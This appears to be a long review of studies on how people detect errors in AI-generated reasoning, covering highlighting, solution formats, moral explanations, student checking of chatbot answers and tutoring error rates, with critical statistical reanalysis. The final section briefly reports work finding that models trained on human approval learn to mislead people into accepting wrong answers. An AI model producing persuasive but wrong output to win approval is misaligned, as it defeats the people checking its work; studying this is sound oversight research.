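Highlights made students faster and more likely to accept a wrong answer. If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point rise for right answers could easily be due to chance.

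Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, highlights would improve accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time, although students would accept more of its wrong answers.

These rates also give a rough prediction of the results in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If nine solutions in ten are wrong, students without highlights should give the right verdict about 73% of the time, almost exactly what Zhou and colleagues found for plain text. Students with highlights should be right only 58% of the time, but the groups that saw colours in the later experiment scored between 81% and 86%.

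Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The later displays added a summary and other features, which may have outweighed any harm from the colours. The errors also differed. A model that overlooks a condition in the question may leave it unmarked and highlight all the facts it did use, so the working looks well supported. An error that GPT-4 planted in one step of a sound solution is less likely to come with misleading highlights. Students in the earlier experiment also had limited time, and some may have checked that the colours matched rather than whether the reasoning was right.

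### Six kinds of working from GPT-5

Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote instead of how a page displayed it. They asked GPT-5 to solve the same problems in six ways:

- The direct answer came without any request for working.
- Plain working followed the instruction to think step by step.
- The repeated version showed several independent attempts and how far their answers agreed.
- The plan-first version set out a plan and then carried it out.
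- The version with subquestions split the problem into smaller ones and solved them in order.
- The template version applied a general method from a stored collection.

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of questions whose answers combine several facts, and a set of logic and symbol puzzles. The researchers tried 140 problems and kept only the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six ways, which probably removed many of the hardest. The solutions averaged just under four steps.

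In the error-finding part of the study, each of the 50 participants checked solutions to one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions were sound and others contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. The table uses the counts in the paper's appendix. An answer of "cannot determine" counts as a detection on a flawed solution and as a false alarm on a sound one. The column for naming the faulty step excludes participants who named no step.

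| Format | Errors detected | False alarms | Faulty step named | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 people |
| Plain working | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 people |
| Repeated attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | None |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 people |
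| Subquestions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 people |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 people |

People detected between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format. The design probably made the errors easier to find than they would be in practice, because someone who had just read a correct solution to a problem could compare the next version with it.

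Lim and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the formats people prefer lead to more false alarms. The plan-first format had the most votes and two and a half times the false alarm rate of plain working, but the difference is between five people and two. If the two formats were equally prone to false alarms, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 42% of such experiments. The evidence for the preference is no stronger, since only 13 of the 50 participants chose the plan-first format, two more than chose the runner-up.

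The researchers also warn that people place high trust in the formats they prefer and have little wish to verify them, but the participants' ratings hardly support this. On a five-point scale, people said they would rely on plain working slightly more than on the plan-first version (4.04 and 3.88). They were also slightly more inclined to verify the plain working, but the 0.2-point difference in averages could easily be due to chance.

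The difference in how well people located the error is more convincing. With plain working, 21 of the 22 people who named a step chose the right one, compared with 12 of 21 for the plan-first format. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in 1,000. Among everyone who saw a flawed solution, including those who named no step, the rates were 88% and 50%.

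Even so, the planted errors may explain part of this result. Lim and colleagues planted errors in only six solutions in each of these two formats, three to GSM8K problems and three to puzzles. GPT-5 had written a different text in each format, so the errors could not be the same, and some may have been harder to identify. One sign is that none of the 12 people who found the right step in the plan-first format also chose the right type of error, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain working. The researchers note that results may depend on the type and position of the error.

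### Whether the experiments disagree about structure

Zhou and colleagues found that structure helps people find errors, while Lim and colleagues found that plain working is best. These results are compatible because "structure" means different things in the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was laid out. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new solution for each format, often with extra material such as a plan or a general method. In the tile problem, the graph and the plain text give the reader the same five steps to check. A reader with a plan-first solution also has to check the plan and decide whether a mistake is in the plan or in the step that carries it out.

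Lim and colleagues also presented every format as separate steps, so their plain working may be closer to Zhou and colleagues' stepped text than to the plain text that did worst in Zhou's study. People who saw subquestions, one of the structured formats, named the faulty step 90.5% of the time, nearly as often as people who saw plain working. This suggests that splitting a solution into small parts does little harm, but that adding a plan or a template might do more.

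The other differences make the numbers hard to compare directly. Errors appeared in 90% of the solutions in one experiment and 43% in the other. Zhou and colleagues had about 31 people per display, each judging ten different problems, while Lim and colleagues had 50 people, each judging one problem several times. Neither experiment included a graph alongside a plan-first solution, so neither tested the other's main result.

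### Longer traces

These solutions fit on one screen, but a reasoning trace can run to more than 100 steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models how they look for errors in a long trace. One first considered whether the plan was reasonable, another started with the key assumptions and results, and a third started by looking for passages where the model kept repeating itself.

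Several participants said the length and repetition stopped them from forming a clear picture of the argument. They also lost track of which statement supported which when the model corrected itself or changed direction. They checked claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a program that flags suspicious sentences and draws the links between them. It looks up factual claims online and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from earlier statements. They tested it on 13 traces in which people had labelled the errors sentence by sentence. On average, it flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct.

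Nearly half of ReasonDiag's false flags resulted from an earlier mistake by the program. In one trace, it rejected the statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The statement is true, but the program had found a similar claim online and treated it as a contradiction. It then flagged 18 sentences in a row, and a user would have had to trace them back to that statement to see that the flags were false.

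Sixteen people tried the program on two traces, one of a 97-step calculation and one of a question about baseball statistics. By following the links backwards, one participant noticed that the model had first recalled some figures with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated them as established. Participants rated the program for locating faulty steps at an average of 6.25 on a seven-point scale. The researchers conclude that it works better than reading the text alone, but no one in the study did that. For the user evaluation, they report ratings but not how many errors participants found or missed.

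Some participants struggled to read the graph. One said that once many lines crossed, it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which". The graphs that helped undergraduates with solutions of four to seven steps may therefore be much less useful for a trace of 97 steps.

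## Missing flaws in reasoning when the conclusion seems right

In most of the maths experiments, a planted error changed the final answer, so readers could catch it by solving the problem themselves. They lose that check when flawed reasoning leads to a conclusion they would accept anyway. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgements. Each of 800 American crowdworkers saw a photograph with a short description of what someone did, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. People reported fewer flaws when the verdict was the one they expected, but they also raised fewer false alarms, which makes the result harder to interpret than the paper suggests.

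### One scenario with and without a flaw

The scenarios came from *Moralise* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,481 real photographs with descriptions to test the moral judgement of models that process images. Park and colleagues took 400 of these scenarios and had GPT-4 write sound reasoning for each, leading either to the verdict in its *Moralise* label or to the opposite one.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a young man in a priority seat on a crowded bus, with a woman holding a walking stick standing beside him. The description says that he has noticed her and has no trouble standing, but stays where he is. The sound version reads:

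1. The man is in a priority seat, and the woman beside him has a walking stick.
2. He could stand without difficulty.
3. Priority seats are for people who find it hard to stand.
4. By staying seated, he puts his own comfort ahead of her need.

The verdict is "morally wrong". The researchers planted one of three flaws:

- An omission removes a premise. Without step 2, nothing in the reasoning rules out that the man needs the seat himself.
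- A contradiction makes two steps conflict. Step 4 might add that the woman can stand as easily as he can.
- An invention adds a detail that is in neither the photograph nor the description, such as a baby in the woman's arms.

The verdict stays the same in all three versions. The researchers also varied the tone. They had GPT-4 insert words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" to make the reasoning sound confident, or "perhaps" and "seems" to make it sound hesitant. A neutral version used neither kind of word.

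Participants then answered three questions in a fixed order. They first answered yes or no to "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Next, they rated how much they agreed with the verdict, from 1 to 7. Last, they used the same scale to say whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

### How many flaws people reported

People reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those that omitted a premise, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invention. Subtracting the 15.5% false-alarm rate leaves 24 percentage points for omissions, 54 for contradictions and 51 for inventions. The 39.4% figure therefore overstates how often people noticed omissions, since about four in ten of those reports would probably have been made even if no premise had been missing.

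Some people who answered "no" when a step was omitted may not have made a mistake, because the question asked about factual or logical errors, not missing premises. Someone who has just read that the young man has no trouble standing can also fill in step 2 without noticing that it is missing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought some omitted steps were too obvious to mention.

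The table splits the results by whether the verdict matched the label. Each row rests on about 100 people.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Minus false alarms | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | 4% | – | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Correct | Omission | 31% | 27 points | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 51 points | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Correct | Invention | 51% | 47 points | 4.68 | 3.02 |
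| Incorrect | Sound | 27% | – | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Incorrect | Omission | 48% | 21 points | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82% | 55 points | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Incorrect | Invention | 78% | 51 points | 2.07 | 1.43 |

People missed 45% of contradictions and 69% of omissions when the verdict was correct, but 18% and 52% when it was incorrect. The researchers assigned verdicts at random, so the verdict caused the difference in reporting. But incorrect verdicts also raised false alarms by 23 points, about as much as they raised reports of real flaws. When false alarms are subtracted from reports of real flaws, the differences between correct and incorrect verdicts are only 4 to 6 points, well within chance.

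People scored higher on d′, a measure of skill from signal detection theory, when the verdict was correct: 1.3 against 0.6 for omissions, 1.9 against 1.5 for contradictions and 1.8 against 1.4 for inventions. A correct verdict did not make people worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed on either measure, but it did make them less inclined to object to any reasoning, sound or flawed.

The answer changes if we assume instead that 27% of people report an error whenever the verdict is incorrect, simply because they dislike it, and that everyone else notices planted flaws as often as people did with correct verdicts. Reporting rates would then be 50% for omissions, 67% for contradictions and 64% for inventions. The omission rate fits, but the actual rates were 15 points higher for contradictions and 14 points higher for inventions, differences that chance would not easily produce. On this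 assumption, people did find more of the conspicuous flaws when they disliked the verdict.

Which reading is right depends partly on what counts as a false alarm. An explanation that defends the man on the bus might argue that he paid the same fare as everyone else and that no rule obliges him to move. Every statement could be true and the steps consistent, so the experiment would class the reasoning as sound. But a reader who reports an error may well be right, because an argument that reaches the wrong moral conclusion has presumably given some consideration the wrong weight. So the 4% for correct verdicts is a more reliable false alarm rate than the 27% for incorrect ones.

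### Whether agreement stops people from checking

Agreement and trust were positively correlated (0.82), and reporting an error correlated negatively with agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). Park and colleagues interpret this as a form of confirmation bias, in which people who agree with a verdict look less closely at the reasons for it.

The correlations would look the same if noticing a flaw made people agree less with the verdict, and the experiment has better evidence for that direction. The researchers planted the flaws at random, and a contradiction lowered average agreement with correct verdicts from 5.86 to 4.62. The order of the questions may have strengthened the link, since someone who has just reported an error is likely to rate the verdict lower. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that agreement causes inattention.

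The correlation between agreement and reporting an error is also weak once the verdict is held constant. It shrinks to −0.15 for correct verdicts and −0.20 for incorrect ones, so agreement accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation in who reported an error.

Another result in the appendix fits the researchers' explanation for omissions but not for the other flaws. When the verdict was correct, 42% of people shown an omission reported no error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. They made up most of the 69% who missed the omission. For contradictions, the figure was only 11%, out of 45% who missed the flaw. If agreement were the main reason people overlooked contradictions, far more of those 45% should have agreed. These figures need some caution because the paper gives a 95% interval of 36% to 48% for the 42%, while a sample of 100 people would give roughly 33% to 52%.

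To test this explanation, researchers would need to know what each person thought before seeing the model's verdict. The labels are a rough substitute. Lin and colleagues' annotators were graduate students in machine learning and related fields who settled disagreements by majority vote, and Park and colleagues describe the labels as a consensus, not as objective truth. When the reasoning was sound, crowdworkers' agreement averaged 5.86 with correct verdicts and 2.54 with incorrect ones, which suggests that they mostly shared that consensus. But some must have thought a verdict labeled incorrect was right, and the analysis groups them with the people who rejected it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that when advice matches what a person already thinks, researchers cannot tell from agreement whether the person relied on it.

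In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) asked students for their views on issues such as the death penalty. Four to six weeks later, 54 of them rated short arguments on both sides while a computer recorded their reading times. Students spent longer on arguments that contradicted their views, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker. This is direct evidence that people examine unwelcome arguments more closely. But the arguments had no planted flaws, so the extra time may have produced more objections without making the students better at finding real mistakes. Experiments with AI advice provide less evidence about this. *What's the Difference?* (2026) notes that advice matching people's first judgement makes them more certain of it, but that researchers have studied its effect on decision time less directly.

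Studies of formal logic separate the two possibilities better, because every argument is either valid or invalid. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow. In a well-known experiment, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Psychologists long took such results to mean that people reason better when they doubt the conclusion.

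*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection theory. The reanalysis showed that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept an argument but did not, in general, change their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although the effect varied with people's reasoning ability. The same account fits much of the moral experiment, where people reported fewer errors, both correctly and falsely, when they liked the verdict.

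*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by the same first author, separated agreement with a decision from agreement with its reasons. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas and chose which adviser they would ask. They chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. Participants therefore did not simply favour advisers that recommended the decision their values pointed to. However, between the two advisers that did recommend it, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference. Choosing an adviser is also a different task from checking one, and the questionnaire could only suggest which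 decision each participant would prefer.

Being asked about errors probably improved everyone's results. Participants were told before reading that they would have to say whether they had found an error, and each person had only one explanation to read. People who use a chatbot for advice get no such reminder, so they may well miss more errors than these participants did.

### Confident wording

Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error, but barely affected agreement or trust.

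| Verdict | Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 |
| Correct | Confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 |
| Correct | Hesitant | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 |
| Incorrect | Neutral | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Incorrect | Confident | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |
| Incorrect | Hesitant | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. They describe these figures as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but the numbers match the averages over all four kinds of reasoning, including the sound explanations. Part of the drop could therefore be due to fewer false alarms. The appendix reports lower detection for each kind of flaw, by up to 10 points and most clearly for omissions, so some real flaws did go unreported. But the table doesn't give the matching false alarm rates for each tone, so readers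 cannot tell whether people became worse at finding flaws or just less willing to report them.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. If the three tones were equally common, the drop from neutral to confident wording averages about 9 points across the two kinds of verdict, roughly twice its standard error. People reported slightly fewer errors with hesitant wording than with neutral wording. Expressions of doubt did help in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but those applied to the answer as a whole, while the hesitant words here were scattered through the steps regardless of where the flaw was.

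Agreement and trust ratings stayed flat, which is evidence against the simple explanation that confident language persuades people. Confident wording still changed how many errors people reported, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that how closely people check depends on how much they agree.

Models may use a confident tone more often than is warranted. In tests of six models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23–36% of the outputs contained words of certainty and 4–9% contained words of doubt.

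### A model given the same question

The researchers also gave the explanations to a language model, with three instructions. One repeated the question people had answered. Another defined the three kinds of flaw, and the last also told the model to check for missing premises.

| Who checked | Sound, flagged | Omission | Contradiction | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
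| Model, same question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, told to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When the model got the same question as people, it was even worse at finding omissions, and its detection rate was only 11 points above its false alarm rate. Giving it definitions raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79% with no extra false alarms. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from not being told that a missing premise counts as an error. People might also improve if they were told this, but the experiment did not test it. When told to concentrate on missing premises, the model wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations and found fewer contradictions and inventions than with definitions alone.

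Park and colleagues argue that omissions are especially dangerous because they are the hardest flaw to notice and the most common in the commercial models they tested. When given definitions, their model judge found omissions in 36–42% of those models' explanations, and two human annotators who reviewed a sample agreed with each other 92% of the time. The evidence for newer models is much weaker. In a later revision, the judge found some flaw in 19–26% of explanations by GPT-5.2, depending on the wording of the request. But the same kind of judge had flagged 20% of sound explanations, so most of the flaws reported for GPT-5.2 may not exist.

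## Students and programmers checking worked answers from chatbots

Engineering students in one experiment rejected 92% of a chatbot's wrong solutions. In another experiment, people learning statistics from a chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors. Both groups were studying the subject, but the engineering students only had to judge four short solutions, while the statistics learners came across the errors as they tried to learn the material.

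### Short solutions to physics questions

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or electromagnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, each with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and a brief reason for it. For each question, they said whether the solution was correct and how confident they were. They were instructed not to use AI.

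The survey used the model's own errors. The researchers had first given GPT-5.1 each of 46 questions from two standard physics tests 100 times. It was right 76% of the time on mechanics and 57% on electromagnetism, and on some questions it chose the same wrong option nearly every time. Both wrong solutions in the survey came from questions it usually got wrong in the same way.

| Solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
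|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electromagnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electromagnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and 78.9% of the right ones, a difference (discrimination) of 0.71. Deutsch and Oca write at one point that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but their counts show the opposite. The 7.9% is based on six acceptances. Even if every judgement were independent, the true rate for the two wrong solutions could be anywhere from 4% to 16%, and other errors might be much harder to spot.

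The researchers begin by distinguishing between knowing that chatbots make mistakes and finding those mistakes. They cite earlier surveys in which most students said they did not fully trust chatbots and did some checking, and infer that students who know about the mistakes may still not detect them systematically. Their own survey did not measure this gap. Its closest result is that students who felt more confident about spotting AI errors made slightly fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.30, p = .066).

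Students who used AI more often tended to make fewer correct judgements (−0.36, p = .025). The score counts both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones as mistakes, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions. Heavy users may therefore have been more suspicious than the others rather than too trusting.

### Subtler errors from a better model

Students did much worse on a longer problem, even though they knew that the solution contained errors. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe two years of a Georgia Tech course on electric power systems, in which an assessment asked students to find, explain and correct ChatGPT's mistakes. In 2023, GPT-4 made nearly a dozen errors in a circuit problem, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. In 2025, the reasoning model o1 made three errors in a related problem. Eleven of 30 students found all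 three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together, the students missed 44% of the errors (40 of 90).

The main error was in the plan. A load draws between −36 and 60 units of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The designer adds an inductor and a switchable capacitor to cancel as much of it as possible across the whole range. ChatGPT cancelled it exactly at the two ends, which leaves 48 units uncancelled in the middle. Cancelling it exactly at −12 and 36 instead leaves at most 24 units anywhere in the range.

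Most of ChatGPT's arithmetic was correct once it chose the two ends, so a student who checked the calculations line by line would find little wrong. One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, reached the same wrong answer and then did not know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is usually a good check, but it fails when the student and the model make the same mistake.

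The students, circuits and number of errors all differed between the two years, so this is not a controlled comparison. Neither assessment measured false alarms. The example is also dated, because OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved both circuit problems essentially correctly. It still illustrates how, when a model makes fewer errors, the remaining ones can be harder to find.

### Physics students using ChatGPT in 2023

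In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) watched 27 students use ChatGPT while solving physics problems. Most of the students were studying physics or a related subject. They had 30 minutes for four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The researchers had checked that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, could not solve the problems directly but could give useful hints. Students could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad.

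Krupp and colleagues report that students rated 47% of the chatbot replies good, while physicists judged only about 22% correct. They also report that the students took 57% of the wrong replies and 91% of the right ones to be correct. These figures are consistent only if the 57% and 91% exclude neutral ratings, which made up 29% of the total. If a neutral rating counts as not accepting a reply, students accepted closer to 40% of the wrong ones. The students also rated only 165 replies to their 272 prompts, and they may have been more careful about the ones they rated.

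Students who had done better on a physics test beforehand also scored higher on the problems. Higher scores don't necessarily mean that these students caught more of ChatGPT's errors, and Krupp and colleagues do not report whether they did. Students with ChatGPT averaged only 1.0 out of 12. A separate group of 12 students with a search engine averaged 1.8, but nine of them took part online, while everyone in the ChatGPT group took part in person.

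*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) provides better evidence about prior knowledge, although it measured how students rated answers, not which mistakes they missed. The researchers gave 102 physics students three questions with four answers each. They labelled all the answers as ChatGPT's but had written one of the four themselves. The other three were wrong, incomplete or misleading. Before reading the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on the question in an exam.

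On the easiest question, which most of the students had seen in an exercise a few weeks earlier, students rated the researchers' answer 4.0 out of 5 on average for scientific accuracy and the faulty answers about 2.1. They still gave the faulty answers an average of about 3.6 for language. On both this question and the second, the gap in accuracy ratings was wider among students who expected to do well on the question.

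Expected score made no difference on the hardest question, which was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a stirred glass of water collect in the middle. Stirring creates an inward flow along the bottom that carries the scraps with it. One faulty answer was that buoyancy causes the effect, with the scraps settling in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". Students rated this answer almost as accurate as the correct one, though the difference was statistically significant.

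Of the 85 students who answered the question, 50 strongly agreed that a chatbot's answers are not always correct. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes could not help the students decide which account of the paper scraps to believe. They may also have judged their own ability poorly, particularly on a problem unlike any they had seen.

### Programmers and Stack Overflow questions

Programmers have an advantage over these students because they can run an answer that contains code. But in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), programmers still overlooked many errors. The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They found at least one error in 52% of the answers.

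Twelve people, 11 of them students, then spent 20 minutes on up to eight of these questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question, they read ChatGPT's answer and a human one, in random order and with the same formatting, and rated both for correctness on a five-point scale. They could run code and search the web, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They completed about five questions each, producing 56 ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

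Kabir and colleagues report that participants failed to identify the wrong answers 39.34% of the time. Participants rated whole answers and did not have to name the mistake. No fraction of 56 or fewer ratings comes to 39.34%, so the researchers must have calculated the figure less directly. If about 35 of the ratings were of wrong answers, the margin of error is at least 16 points.

When participants had missed an error, the researchers asked them why. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's explanations had seemed logical and insightful, or its solutions complete and easy to read. Six mentioned their lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing errors. With so few participants, only a strong relationship would have been statistically significant.

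The polish of ChatGPT's answers could plausibly explain participants' mistakes, but this study did not test that. Participants were explaining their own mistakes after the fact, and they had rated ChatGPT's answers no more comprehensive than the human ones (3.98 and 3.89, a difference well within chance). Better evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in both right and wrong answers.

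The kind of error also affected whether participants caught it. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking meant running the code or reading long documentation. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports as soon as someone runs the program. Another 48% were logic errors, which may not produce an error message.

These results come from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, so the 52% figure does not apply to current models. The rate at which people overlooked mistakes may not either, because some of GPT-3.5's mistakes were glaring, such as a loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10.

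### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

People who use a chatbot to learn a subject are seldom asked to judge its answers. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation. The study used a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, with factual errors about the topic at hand planted in its replies. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot as they liked, along with an online textbook and web search. They could report a problem with a button under every reply, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

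In *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article in her university's Stevens News, Li puts the average chance of successfully reporting an error at about 15%. Participants therefore missed at most about 85% of errors, since they may have noticed some without reporting them. However, they had a reason to report what they noticed and the means to check it.

Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The researchers did not assign people to the groups purely at random, but a gap of about 35 points is hard to explain by differences between the groups alone. People solved these problems while using the chatbot, not in a later test, so part of the drop may reflect wrong information that they copied and would soon have forgotten.

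Errors hurt performance on the practice problems more for people who knew less statistics beforehand. The news article does not mention whether these people also reported fewer errors. People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English reported fewer errors, while those who trusted the chatbot less reported more. Some participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. As Li points out, this does not work for someone who knows little about the subject or has learned it wrongly.

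### How many errors reach a student

The harm also depends on how often a chatbot makes mistakes. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, counted GPT-4's errors in a mock statistics exam at LMU Munich. Seventy students answered up to 38 tasks, and GPT-4 commented on each answer, guided by the lecturers' solution. The researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found errors in 167 (6.99%). They counted anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner as an error, so plainly false statements were rarer.

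The average student received 34.1 pieces of feedback, of which 2.4 contained an error. If students miss a share m of the errors, then

errors missed per student = 34.1 × 0.0699 × m.

The table applies each study's miss rate to 100 students taking a single mock exam, who would receive about 239 pieces of faulty feedback. At the 85% miss rate from the statistics tutor study, each student would miss an average of 2.0 errors.

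| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Faulty pieces of feedback missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca, short physics solutions | 7.9% | 19 |
| Kabir and colleagues, programming answers | 39% | 94 |
| Talkington and Molzahn, circuit problem | 44% | 106 |
| Krupp and colleagues, physics problems | 57% | 136 |
| Li, Song and colleagues, statistics tutor | 85% | 203 |

The last row is probably the best guide because it comes from beginners learning the same subject, but nobody has measured how many errors students notice in feedback like this.

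Two tasks produced 64 of the 167 errors, and 13 tasks produced none. Feedback on wrong answers contained an error 11% of the time, compared with 2.6% for right answers. At those rates, a student who got 25 of 34 tasks wrong would receive about 3.0 pieces of faulty feedback, and one who got nine wrong would receive about 1.6. The weaker student is presumably also less able to recognise the errors.

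Herklotz and colleagues separate the errors that students should notice from those they probably would not. In ten cases GPT-4 rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros and gave 30 cents instead, and a student can see that the two amounts are almost the same. In 30 other cases it explained the result as if a variable counted the children in a household, when the variable recorded only whether there were any. A student who has just got that question wrong has little reason to object. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) makes a similar distinction, based on students' own accounts: they catch false references, which they can look up, but not flawed reasoning. Such accounts can include only the errors that students eventually discovered.

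### When nobody points out the error

Half of the solutions in the survey by Deutsch and Oca were wrong, compared with 7% of the feedback in Munich. Students may miss more errors when most feedback is sound, just as people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. When errors are rare, suspicion also leads to a larger share of mistaken objections. If the Munich students had been as suspicious as the engineers, who rejected 21% of correct solutions, the average student would have objected to 2.2 faulty pieces of feedback and 6.7 sound ones, so three quarters of the objections would have been mistaken.

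Many classroom exercises also tell students that there are errors to find. In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026), some students solved hard algorithm problems while others looked for errors in ChatGPT's solutions. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong or left incomplete.

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, went further and showed students that the code had failed. In a beginners' programming course in Auckland, 917 students described a program in words, and GPT-4o mini wrote it. Whenever the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system tried to replace it with a version that ran but failed at least one of them. Students had been warned to expect mistakes and could see which test had failed.

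Students were more likely to edit the code themselves, and to succeed on their next attempt, after a planted bug than after one of the model's own failures. The planted bugs were small faults in otherwise correct programs, which probably made them easier to repair. The experiment did not measure how often students missed bugs, because the tests had already revealed them. It suggests that beginners can often fix a fault once they know it exists, but an explanation of a statistical idea has no such test to reveal its faults.

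Someone learning a method also lacks the knowledge needed to check an answer. The undergraduates who checked grade-school maths could redo any step they doubted, but a student who asks how to interpret a regression does not yet know how. Students can check a textbook, but that takes time away from the problem they are trying to solve, and most participants who used the statistics tutor failed to detect its errors even though they could consult one.

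A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested changes to the chatbot's style. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors in logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. Because it sounded equally unsure about everything, learners could not use its warnings to tell which replies to check.

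## How a model's training changes whether people spot its mistakes

The length and tone of a chatbot's replies affected how well statistics learners coped with its errors, and both depend largely on how a company trains the model. In two studies, people checked a model's answers before and after further training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that people judged maths solutions less accurately after the model was rewarded only for right answers. Also rewarding the model for solutions that were easy to check prevented this decline. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained on human approval. The models in both papers are now several generations old.

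### Maths solutions trained only to be right

In work at OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues called an output legible if a reader could easily check it. They measured legibility by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit.

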